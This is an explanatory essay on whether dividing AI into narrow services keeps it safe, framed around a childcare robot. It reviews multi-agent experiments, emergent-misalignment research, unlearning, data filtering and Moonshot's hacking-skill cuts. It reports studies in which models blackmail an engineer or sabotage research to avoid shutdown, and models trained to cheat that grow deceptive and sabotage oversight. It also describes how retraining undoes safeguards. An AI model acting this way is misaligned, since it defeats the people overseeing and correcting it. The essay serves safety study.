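Ngo thought many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and gave writing his own comments as an example. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, essays and general background knowledge, and which changed as he wrote. He could not see how one service would hold that impression while another wrote the essay. A carer's sense of how Ruth is doing today is similar. It draws on her early waking, the bite, her untouched lunch and her quietness since, and it affects nearly every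 other decision about her care.

Ngo objected to a requirement that people design, or at least understand, an AI's parts and the connections between them, but he did not deny that a powerful AI could have parts. He expected systems that learn their own internal structure to do better. Without the requirement, he added, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would still be unsafe in all the standard ways.

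Ngo also argued that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks. In the robot, the lunch, play and door services all have to understand speech, recognise faces and guess what someone will do next. Building these abilities once and sharing them would probably be cheaper. It would be cheaper still if the shared system could learn new jobs quickly, without retraining, but then the manufacturer would have built a general-purpose learner.

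Even if the services stay separate, Ngo expected trouble from an "overseer service" trained to combine them for arbitrary tasks. It would need broad knowledge of the world, superhuman planning, and probably training on very long tasks so that it could carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the services to pursue them.

Nate Soares made a starker version of the argument in July 2022, in a post reviewing many researchers' plans for making AI safe. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the proposals. In a reply to an imaginary Drexler, he said he expected that anyone who splits a system into services will either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", which makes the services irrelevant, or put so much general intelligence into one of them that it contains "a whole alignment problem (hard parts and all)".

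Ngo described a trade-off in which a designer could in principle accept moderate risk in exchange for moderately powerful services. Soares saw no such middle ground, because he expects general ability to arrive in a jump. In what he calls the "sharp left turn", a system's abilities suddenly carry over to many new areas, but the good behaviour it learned in training does not. The post summarises his views without arguing for them in full, so a reader who doubts the jump has little reason to accept that there is no middle ground.

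Soares was also asking whether services could help end the worldwide danger from advanced AI, and a service that only minds children is irrelevant to that goal. Parents only need their children looked after. A coordinator for that job needs roughly what a good babysitter knows and does not have to invent new technology, so weak services are less of a problem for childcare than for Soares's purpose. The other half of his dilemma remains, because a good babysitter is already a general-purpose learner.

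### Drexler's replies

Drexler's open agency allows one very capable model to fill every role. He could therefore accept that the coordinator understands as much as a babysitter does and still deny that it is the agent Soares fears, because as coordinator it would propose plans for other parts to check and carry out. They would then disagree mainly about whether a general system will keep to a limited role, and less about whether the coordinator is general.

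Drexler also disputed the idea that a single agent would be simpler. In correspondence with Shah, he said it seems simpler because its mechanism is hidden inside an opaque box. A single agent that rescues both children still has to notice the danger, estimate how long each child has, think of plans, compare them and act. Putting those functions in one network hides them but doesn't remove them. In his proposal for open agencies, Drexler said that merging planning, decisions, action and auditing into one process would have drawbacks, and that "any gains in simplicity would be illusory."

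This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one agent needs less machinery. It is weaker against Ngo, who argued that training can share machinery in ways no engineer would think of. Language models are the best example, and by 2023 they had weakened Drexler's own confidence in the argument.

His remaining reply is that the coordinator can consist of bounded parts. Ngo guessed that Drexler would say this, and Shah said he would make the same argument himself. In the robot, one part might list the dangers and another estimate how long each can wait. Several others would propose plans, another would compare them, and the checking service would review the chosen plan. Each part would answer one question and keep no memory of it. Drexler adds in his report that a system of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent, since its members can compete with and criticise one another.

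For the choking emergency, this could work if the parts were fast enough. The parts that propose plans would need a babysitter's broad understanding, but they would use it for a second at a time and would have no goal that lasts until six. Planning the whole day is also manageable, because a planner could write a schedule that the parents approve before they leave. Decisions about the next half hour are harder. Whether to cancel the trip to the garden because Ruth is upset depends on what has happened since noon, so some part has to keep track of the afternoon and aim for it to go well. Ngo and Shah agreed that their dispute came down to how well tasks like this can be divided.

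### The pull towards a single agent

Even if a coordinator made of bounded parts works, manufacturers may not keep the parts separate. The writer Gwern Branwen argues that tool AIs, which advise while people act, will tend to lose out to agents. One reason is speed. When engineers speed up some steps of a process, the slowest remaining step limits the whole, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If a person's share of the total time is *h*, then

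greatest possible speed-up = 1/*h*.

In Gwern's example, if a person accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading system, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed. Suppose the robot needs 50 seconds to ask the parents and get an answer, and the parents account for 45 of them. Then *h* is 0.9, and even an infinitely fast robot would save only 5 seconds. Saving much more time would require the robot to act without asking the parents.

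The person's contribution also shrinks as the machine improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, players were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Parents who have approved two hundred sensible requests in a row will probably approve the next one without reading it.

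Gwern's second reason is that acting helps a system learn. A medical trial that shifts patients towards the more promising treatments can reach an answer sooner than one with a fixed plan, and neural networks do better when they can choose which parts of an input to examine closely. A robot that hides a toy and watches whether Sam looks for it will learn more about him than one that only watches. An agent can also always choose to only give advice, so in principle it can do at least as well as a tool.

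The evidence on learning is mixed. Language models learned most of what they know by reading, a very passive way to learn, although developers now add considerable reinforcement learning to make them useful for long tasks. The commercial argument has held up better. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, another page of the online supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that AI companies are trying to make their systems act as agents because users want agents. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the move toward agents, and both are likely to be stronger in childcare than in most businesses.

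*Tools want to become agents* adds that if a person asks a planning tool for the best plan that uses only the person's own resources, those resources include the tool itself. The tool may be the most capable of them, so the best plan may be to let it act. For example, a robot that could only advise the parents of a choking child would, if it were honest, advise them to let it use its arms.

Ngo expected the same thing to happen in companies. A chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy has no reason to stay, and the separate systems would then merge into one with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats under discussion. Shah thought people could stay involved with little effort, since they would only need to check an AI adviser's work, much as a driver checks a route from Google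 Maps. Ngo replied that this would leave people in the position of a board of directors with a finger over the stop button. In the childcare case, Sam and Ruth's parents would have to be ready to stop the robot all afternoon.

### Modular parts or one trained system

Shah agreed with Drexler that collections of services would come first, because they need less computing power and data. But Shah expected well-integrated systems to replace them, one task at a time, as models grew. In image recognition and language processing, networks that learned the whole task from examples had already overtaken programs that engineers had assembled from separate steps, and the same change seemed to be under way in robotics.

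Drexler did not object to training a system end to end on a task. In his report, he describes such training as powerful but bounded in scope, and argues that broad abilities are best built by combining well-focused ones. On this view, a manufacturer could train the lunch service as one network, from camera image to arm movement, without merging it with the door service.

Shah separated the question of whether a system is modular and transparent or integrated and opaque from the question of whether an integrated system pursues long-term goals. Shah disagreed with Drexler mainly about the first question, and thought it reasonable to expect even integrated systems to specialise in bounded tasks and not to search widely for long-term plans. Shah still worried that a trained system might contain a planning process with its own goals. By this reasoning, a robot run by a single network from noon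 to six would be harder to inspect than a collection of services, but it would not necessarily be an open-ended agent.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the same discussions, doubted that narrow services could do some of the jobs that safety requires, such as predicting how disruptive a new technology will be. Dai argued that there are few past cases to learn from, and a narrow system would probably miss whatever was new about the next one. A general-purpose reasoner might manage it, but it could also replace many of the narrow services, so the world would already have moved past the services model. Shah answered that people might break hard questions into easier ones that simple systems could handle, but had no detailed account of how to do that here.

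The robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. A coordinator that can come up with the idea of carrying Sam to the door can almost certainly choose a lunch and talk to a visitor. The manufacturer might still keep a separate lunch service because it is cheaper or faster, or because it has no access to the phone, but would no longer need the service's skill at choosing lunches.

Developers now adapt one large model to many tasks, and *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post about Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), explains why. Training a separate model from scratch for every task is practical when training takes little compute, but very wasteful when training a good model takes around 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

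One commenter on the post argued that the copies of ChatGPT are much closer to a single entity than to Drexler's ecosystem, because they have the same values and memories and no internal factions. The post's author replied that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was a bounded service that did not plot with its copies. The author added that human assistants can also be very general without making human labour any less specialised.

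Both descriptions would fit a robot whose eight services were copies of one model with different permissions. Its weakness would be that the copies share the same judgement. If the model has learned that it is kinder not to mention a small fall, the coordinator, the messages service and the checking service will all tend to apply the same rule.

### Teams of agents compared with single agents

The best measurements of how dividing work affects performance come from software agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with the same tools, instructions and computing budget, for 260 combinations in all. In one kind of team, a lead agent coordinates the others by splitting up the job, handing out the parts, checking what comes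 back and combining it. The table shows the average scores for the single agent and for that team.

| Task | Single agent | Team with a lead agent | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line computer work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
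| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, and the lead agent then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks require an agent to make an object in steps that depend on one another. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary. Because the computation budget was fixed, the messages between agents left the team less computation for the problem than the single agent had.

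Across the tasks and team designs, teams scored 0.3% worse than single agents on average, though some did much better and others much worse. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This fits Shah's expectation, since a team can add less when the models are better, though people may then give the models harder tasks. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in earlier research, where the gains from extra agents levelled off or reversed as teams grew because agents repeated one another's work and had to coordinate more.

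A lead agent helped most clearly by catching mistakes. Kim and colleagues used the logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, relative to a single agent. The factor was 17.2 in teams whose members never communicated and 4.4 in teams with a lead agent. These factors are not error rates, since teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. The factor for extra work also did not predict performance once the researchers accounted for other differences.

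Looking after toddlers involves tasks like those at both ends of the table. Watching two rooms at once divides as easily as the financial research does, so one process can follow Sam while another follows Ruth without any loss. Rescuing both children with one pair of arms is more like the Minecraft task, where each step depends on the previous one and sending messages delays the work.

The experiment is only a partial test of the dispute. It used 2025 models and no robots. Every team member, including the lead agent, was a general model, so the results show what happens when generalists divide up a job but provide little evidence about combining the narrow services that Drexler described in 2019. The gains in financial analysis support the idea that a coordinator can be worth having, but they give no reason to think that a narrow coordinator would be enough.

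### Robots with one model and with two

Robot makers still separate the model that plans from the model that controls movement, as in Google's Gemini Robotics 2. The split depends more on how fast each model must respond than on the kind of task. Balance and grip need correcting many times a second, which is too fast for a large model that reasons about the whole scene, so a faster system does that work. A single planner handles whatever comes up, with no separate models for cooking, nursing or answering the door.

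The alternative is to have one general model handle both coordination and movement. Zhu and colleagues did this on a robot arm with mixed results, and Anthropic's researchers could not yet do it with a humanoid. These tests and Google's used different robots and tasks, so they can't show which arrangement is better for childcare. They suggest that a separate movement system is still useful, and that something general coordinates the work in both arrangements.

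The coordinator is also a weak point. Google's planning model often misjudged how far along a task was, and a planner with that fault will call the next service too early or too late. Drexler's side has better evidence on checking. Zhu and colleagues added a second model to review each movement, and it reduced harm. A separate critic can therefore make a general planner safer, at least when the danger is visible in a single movement. That test doesn't show whether a critic can spot a plan that looks harmless at every step but goes wrong over an afternoon.

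### General ability without a general part

So far the worry has been that the coordinator must be general. General ability might also come from the connections between limited systems, even if no single system has it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and credits Drexler's services model as a precedent. Drexler presented the collection of services mostly as an alternative to a dangerous agent, while the paper treats it as something that could itself become dangerous.

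Their example is a group of agents that produces a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a lead agent assigns the work and writes the summary. Together they can do what none of them can do alone. The researchers expect such networks to grow because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks and the strongest general model costs too much. Shared protocols that let agents find and hire one another make this easier.

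If a network already contains most of the skills, a better system for distributing tasks might make it generally capable almost at once. Tomašev and colleagues also think a network could become general without a coordinator, because agents could borrow or buy skills directly from each other. The network might even include people, if it sets the goals and hires humans only for small specialised jobs or physical work. They suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects, but accept that there may be no clear moment when a network becomes general.

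The argument partly rests on the limits of single models, which have receded quickly. In 2025 the researchers wrote that most models managed software tasks of less than three hours. By late 2026 the best models often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. This progress makes general ability less likely to appear in a network before it appears in a single model. It affects the argument from cost less, because specialists may remain cheaper however good the best model becomes.

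For a household robot, the patchwork undermines the permissions in the table of services. When Ruth locks herself in the bathroom, a robot without a lock-opening service has to wait for her parents. But if its messages service may contact other companies' agents, it can hire a locksmith's agent, pay through a banking agent, and have the house's security system let the locksmith in. The robot can then get any lock in the house opened, even though no part of it has learned to pick one. The invented design prevents this by letting the messages service contact only the parents. A manufacturer would feel some pressure to relax that rule, because most parents would want the locksmith in a case like Ruth's.

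Tomašev and colleagues are fairly hopeful that people could govern such a network. Messages between agents are visible, unlike the inside of a large model, so an overseer can record, limit and stop them. They propose tying each agent's permissions to a registered role, sending requests between different kinds of agent through a monitored gateway that deliberately slows them down, and halting activity automatically when certain measures rise too fast. This is close to Drexler's case for services and has the same drawback. Checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless the rules of the market reward safety. The researchers also warn that a capable network could send human checkers more requests than they can examine.

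They count it as an advantage that the agents may be copies of one model, since copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. But copies are also worse at checking one another because they are alike.

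## What remains inside a general model trained for one job

A manufacturer that builds the childcare robot's services from copies of one general model has to fit that model to the job. The cheapest way is to give it written instructions. The manufacturer could also fine-tune it on childcare, try to delete knowledge that a carer doesn't need, or train a smaller model to copy it. The most expensive way is to train a new model from scratch on text that leaves out some subjects. These methods differ in how much of the general model they leave in place and in how easily what they remove can be recovered.

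### Instructions

A developer might prompt the model to look after two toddlers until six and discuss nothing else. If a visitor asks for help with a tax return, the robot will probably decline. But it could still do the tax return, and a cleverly worded request might get it to. A dangerous request could get past the instructions in the same way.

A new role can also weaken good behaviour that the developer trained into a model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4 through an invented scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. They think that safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that without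 this character the model falls back on what it has read about AIs, much of it science fiction. A manufacturer that renames the model Nanny and gives it a cheerful personality may therefore weaken its safety training. The manufacturer would have to test the robot in that role instead of relying on the developer's results.

### Fine-tuning on flawed examples

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's parameters only slightly. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), argued that it rarely alters the model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a little more training can bring back abilities that seemed to have gone.

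Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the job. Suppose the manufacturer fine-tunes the model on thousands of conversations about childcare, and some of the advice in them is wrong. Experiments with language models suggest that the robot could then behave badly in ways unrelated to childcare, as well as giving bad advice about naps.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the researchers framed as educational. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, according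 to the follow-up *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

The educational control suggests that the flawed code alone was not the cause. Someone who writes insecure code for a class is doing what the teacher asked, while someone who slips it into a customer's program is careless or malicious, and the difference apparently affected what the models learned. Context could matter for first aid too, so if the manufacturer trains the robot on examples of a carer striking a toddler hard between the shoulder blades, each example should probably show that the child is choking.

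Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on one kind of answer at a time, then asked the resulting model 44 questions designed to bring out bad behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Merely wishing for more power did not count.

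Models fine-tuned on correct answers stayed aligned, while every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for a manufacturer, whose checkers are more likely to miss subtle errors.

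Small models can also become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, scoring its answers from 0 (most misaligned) to 9 (most aligned) and counting scores below 3 as misaligned. The original model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that Edward Turner and colleagues also reached 40% with a model of 14 billion parameters, while 99% of its answers remained coherent. In the OLMo experiments, questions about safety and harm usually produced the most misaligned answers, and questions about worldview or everyday relationships produced fewer.

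### Why the damage spreads

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features, many of which a person can interpret. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misbehaviour. Of the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly, the strongest responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters in the text the model had learned from, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the models fine-tuned on bad data behave better. Several of the other nine related to sarcasm, including one that responded to satirical bad advice.

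One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text. When it is fine-tuned on bad answers, the easiest way to make such answers more likely is to strengthen a character who would give them. That character also does other things, such as recommending crime.

In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers trained another OpenAI model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A grader gives only a score, so the model could not have picked up a malicious tone from example answers. It still became misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. A version without safety training became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary one, so safety training gave some protection here, though it had made little difference when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples.

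### Keeping the damage narrow

Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of bad ones. With code, even mild misalignment appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure, but with health advice, 25% bad examples were enough. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the model's answers to the 44 questions still showed nothing wrong. A manufacturer that monitored this feature during training might therefore detect a problem before its ordinary tests could.

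The damage also took surprisingly little training to repair. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, a model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. The same amount of training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the rate to 0.5%. But when training ended, the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Good examples from another subject seem to have mostly stopped the misalignment from spreading beyond code, while leaving more of the original fault in place. Similarly, a childcare robot that had learned bad advice about naps could stop recommending crime after brief training on good medical advice, but still give the bad advice about naps.

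Wang and colleagues warn that a light repair will not work for every kind of misbehaviour. Models they trained to cheat on real programming tasks showed no broad malice, and one scored zero on the 44 questions, but the models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. This is closer to the danger in childcare, where a robot might learn to raise its score by hiding a child's fall, and the 44 questions would probably not reveal this behaviour.

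### Training for good behaviour

If bad habits can spread from one subject to others, good ones might as well. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with a test on which earlier Claude models had done badly. In each fictional scenario, the AI has a strong goal and a chance to achieve it, or to avoid being shut down, by doing something unethical. In the best-known version, it can blackmail an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three scenarios, which tested for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

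The researchers suspected a gap in the safety training. It had consisted almost entirely of chats, so the model had rarely practised behaving well while working on its own with tools. They tried to fill the gap with several kinds of training examples.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI behaves well | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
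| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More scenarios with explanations | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chats advising people on ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The scenarios in the second row show the AI turning down almost exactly the temptations in the test, but they barely helped. Explanations helped much more. The advice chats, in which the person has the dilemma and the AI only helps them think it through, did as well as the largest set of scenarios while using about one twenty-eighth as much text.

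The training methods' results differed more on separate audits of other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour there, while the advice chats produced the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the test before release, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on other methods. Kutasov and colleagues regard training on the test as risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

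A robot manufacturer could easily mistake a narrow fix for a general one. Suppose that in trials the robot sometimes fails to tell the parents about a small fall. The manufacturer trains it on thousands of small falls until it reports every one, and declares the problem solved. The robot may still fail to mention that the child refused lunch or that a stranger rang the bell. To find out, the manufacturer would need to test the robot on situations left out of its training. It might also get better results by training the robot to advise a nervous babysitter on whether to own up to a mistake, although nobody has tried this with a robot.

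The method depends on careful data preparation. In the last step of preparing the advice chats, Claude rewrote each answer to match the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, misbehaviour on the test was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can end up with different values after identical alignment training, depending on which documents of this kind they trained on beforehand. A manufacturer that buys a general model may know little about those documents, so the same childcare training could produce noticeably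 different carers from two suppliers' models.

All of this concerns what a model tends to do. Kutasov and colleagues could not rule out situations in which a well-behaved Claude model would still do something harmful, and they don't expect their methods to prevent a model from learning to cheat on its rewards. The robot would also keep every ability it had before the training, so a manufacturer worried about those abilities would have to remove them.

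### Deleting abilities afterwards

*Unlearning* means further training that tries to remove a particular ability and keep the rest. One common method minimises

error on examples to keep − error on examples to forget,

so the model gets better at the first group as it gets worse at the second. The results look good until somebody retrains the model. Many experiments have brought the lost ability back with a few more training steps, and O'Brien and colleagues note that several hundred steps or fewer have been enough to undo the existing safeguards of this type.

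Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether even perfect unlearning would last. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text and another, the ideal, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the ideal model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, on Korean text as well as English, and trained a new model with random parameters to copy the same outputs. Finally, they trained all three on Korean for up to 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the other two learned much more slowly. A parallel experiment, in which the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

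Two models can therefore give the same answers even when only one of them still has an ability that could easily be recovered. A safety inspector who only questioned a robot could not tell which kind it was. This may be tolerable for a robot whose parameters never change after release, but many robots will keep learning, and owners may be able to modify them.

### Copying into a new model

The new copy did well because it had never learned Korean. Training one model on the outputs of another is called *distillation*, and developers already use it to make small, fast models from large ones. A robot that has to react within a second needs such a model on board, so its manufacturer might well be using distillation anyway. Lee and colleagues found that if developers apply ordinary, fragile unlearning to the large model before distilling it, the new model learns most of the useful abilities and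 few of the unwanted ones.

How well the unlearning works still matters. In the arithmetic experiment, one method left the large model with 80% accuracy on the sums it was meant to keep and 1.3% on those it was meant to lose. Another method left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the copy made from that model resisted relearning less.

Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one just enough. They mixed its parameters with random noise,

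new parameters = (1 − *α*) × old parameters + *α* × *β* × noise,

and then trained it to recover by copying the outputs of the undamaged version. With *α* at 0 nothing changes, and with *α* and *β* both at 1 the model starts afresh. Higher values of *α* gave more lasting removal and required more computing. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model trained from the beginning on perfectly filtered text, for 60–80% of the computing.

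The method worked less well on a real model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, when Lee and colleagues used it to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and hacking. The model resisted relearning better than after unlearning alone, but it scored 4.88% lower on average on a broad test of general knowledge. They attribute this partly to using only 0.015% as much text as the original training, and expect a large developer to do better. A childcare robot could lose useful knowledge in the same way, such as which houseplants are poisonous.

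These experiments all remove a few named abilities and keep the rest. A manufacturer that used deletion to turn a general model into a narrow carer would have to list everything a carer should not be able to do. It could instead distil only the large model's answers about childcare into a small new model. This would probably produce a much narrower robot, but that robot might not know what to do when Ruth locks herself in the bathroom.

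### Leaving material out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, tested whether leaving a subject out of a model's training data prevents the model from learning it. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Some were trained on unfiltered data. For others, a filter removed documents that contained two or more terms from a list related to biological weapons, about 8% of the total. In a less strict version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

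The researchers tested the models on biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered text did no better than chance, though their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's. After 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, the filtered models still resisted relearning it more than ten times better than models protected by methods applied after training.

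*Circuit-breaking*, one of those later methods, scrambles a model's internal activity whenever a forbidden subject comes up. It quickly stopped working when the researchers retrained the models on Wikipedia text with no dangerous content. The filtered models didn't regain any of the missing knowledge after the same retraining.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each answerable from the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when given the summary, but models with circuit-breaking did not. Combining the two protections gave the best overall coverage, though no model resisted an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the text.

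The researchers also tried teaching the models false information about the subject, because they thought a wrong belief would be harder to correct than a gap would be to fill. This didn't help much and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because any practice with biology made guessing easier.

Childcare is a difficult subject to filter. A robot has to know that bleach, button batteries and a grandmother's pills can kill a toddler, and the same facts would help someone who wanted to hurt one. Filtering out text about locks might not prevent a robot from opening them, because a general-purpose learner could still look at a lock and work out how it opens. The biology experiments offer little evidence about this kind of reasoning, since their test questions mostly asked for facts.

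### Moonshot's cut to hacking skills

Hacking also depends partly on reasoning, and in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It planned to let anyone download the model's parameters, after which it could not have withdrawn the model or controlled its use. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found during development that material on cyberattacks had got into both the text for a middle stage of training and the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed this material from both, kept the general programming material, and trained a version without the cuts for comparison.

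*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's test of how well models exploit real software flaws. The test uses recently discovered flaws in widely used software such as Linux, according to KV.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
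| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also kept its score below that of DeepSeek's model, which met Moonshot's stated aim of not advancing what openly available models can do in hacking. However, the cuts removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new version had gained over Kimi K3, or about a sixth, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

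There are at least two possible reasons why so much of the ability remained. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training on top, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. Second, exploiting a flaw depends heavily on understanding programs, and the model became much better at programming in general. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which AI agents do practical computer work, K3 scored 13% and K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%. The scores don't show which reason matters more. The cuts were much less effective than the biology filter, which worked from the beginning of training and covered a subject made up largely of separate facts.

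K3's weakness at hacking may have been a side effect of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the weakness to US science adviser Michael Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable. If this is true, K3 could have missed abilities that Fable's outputs rarely displayed. The accusation is unproven, but the gap did not last long once Moonshot trained K3 further.

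The evidence on all these methods fairly consistently suggests that giving a general model a narrow job, such as childcare, does not make it a narrow system. A manufacturer can weaken particular abilities, sometimes lastingly, but it has to choose them in advance and accept more computing, less general knowledge or a less useful model. It could instead keep the knowledge and control access to it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes research on confining risky knowledge to separate modules that a model's operator can switch on or off. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement, in which a filtered model can consult a database of the missing material only when it is working for someone trusted. The parents could then give the robot access to a guide to bathroom locks while Ruth is stuck behind the door, and remove it afterwards. In both cases, the protection would depend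 on who controls access.

### Learning in the home

Under Drexler's separation of learning from use, each robot would work with fixed parameters and the manufacturer would do the learning. Families would like a robot that could learn that a child will only sleep with the toy rabbit, or that the stair gate sticks, without waiting for the manufacturer's next release. The robot could do this by keeping notes and reading them back, or by adjusting its own parameters each night on the day's experience.

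Notes don't change the parameters the manufacturer tested, but they bypass filtering. A robot that has never learned about locks or medicines can still use a web page or manual it has saved, just as the filtered models could use a scientific summary. The manufacturer could restrict what the robot reads, but a robot that needs the internet to look up a rash can also find many other things there.

Nightly adjustments threaten the protections that developers add after training. The Wikipedia experiment suggests this could happen without anyone intending harm, since ordinary text was enough to undo circuit-breaking. Filtering would probably survive, because a robot caring for toddlers would encounter far less about weapons than the 300 million tokens that the filtered models withstood. A robot that both kept notes and retrained itself would be exposed in both of the ways that O'Brien and colleagues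 attacked their models, and none of their protections held when they combined the two. But they were deliberately trying to recover dangerous knowledge, and a household would rarely come close to that by accident.

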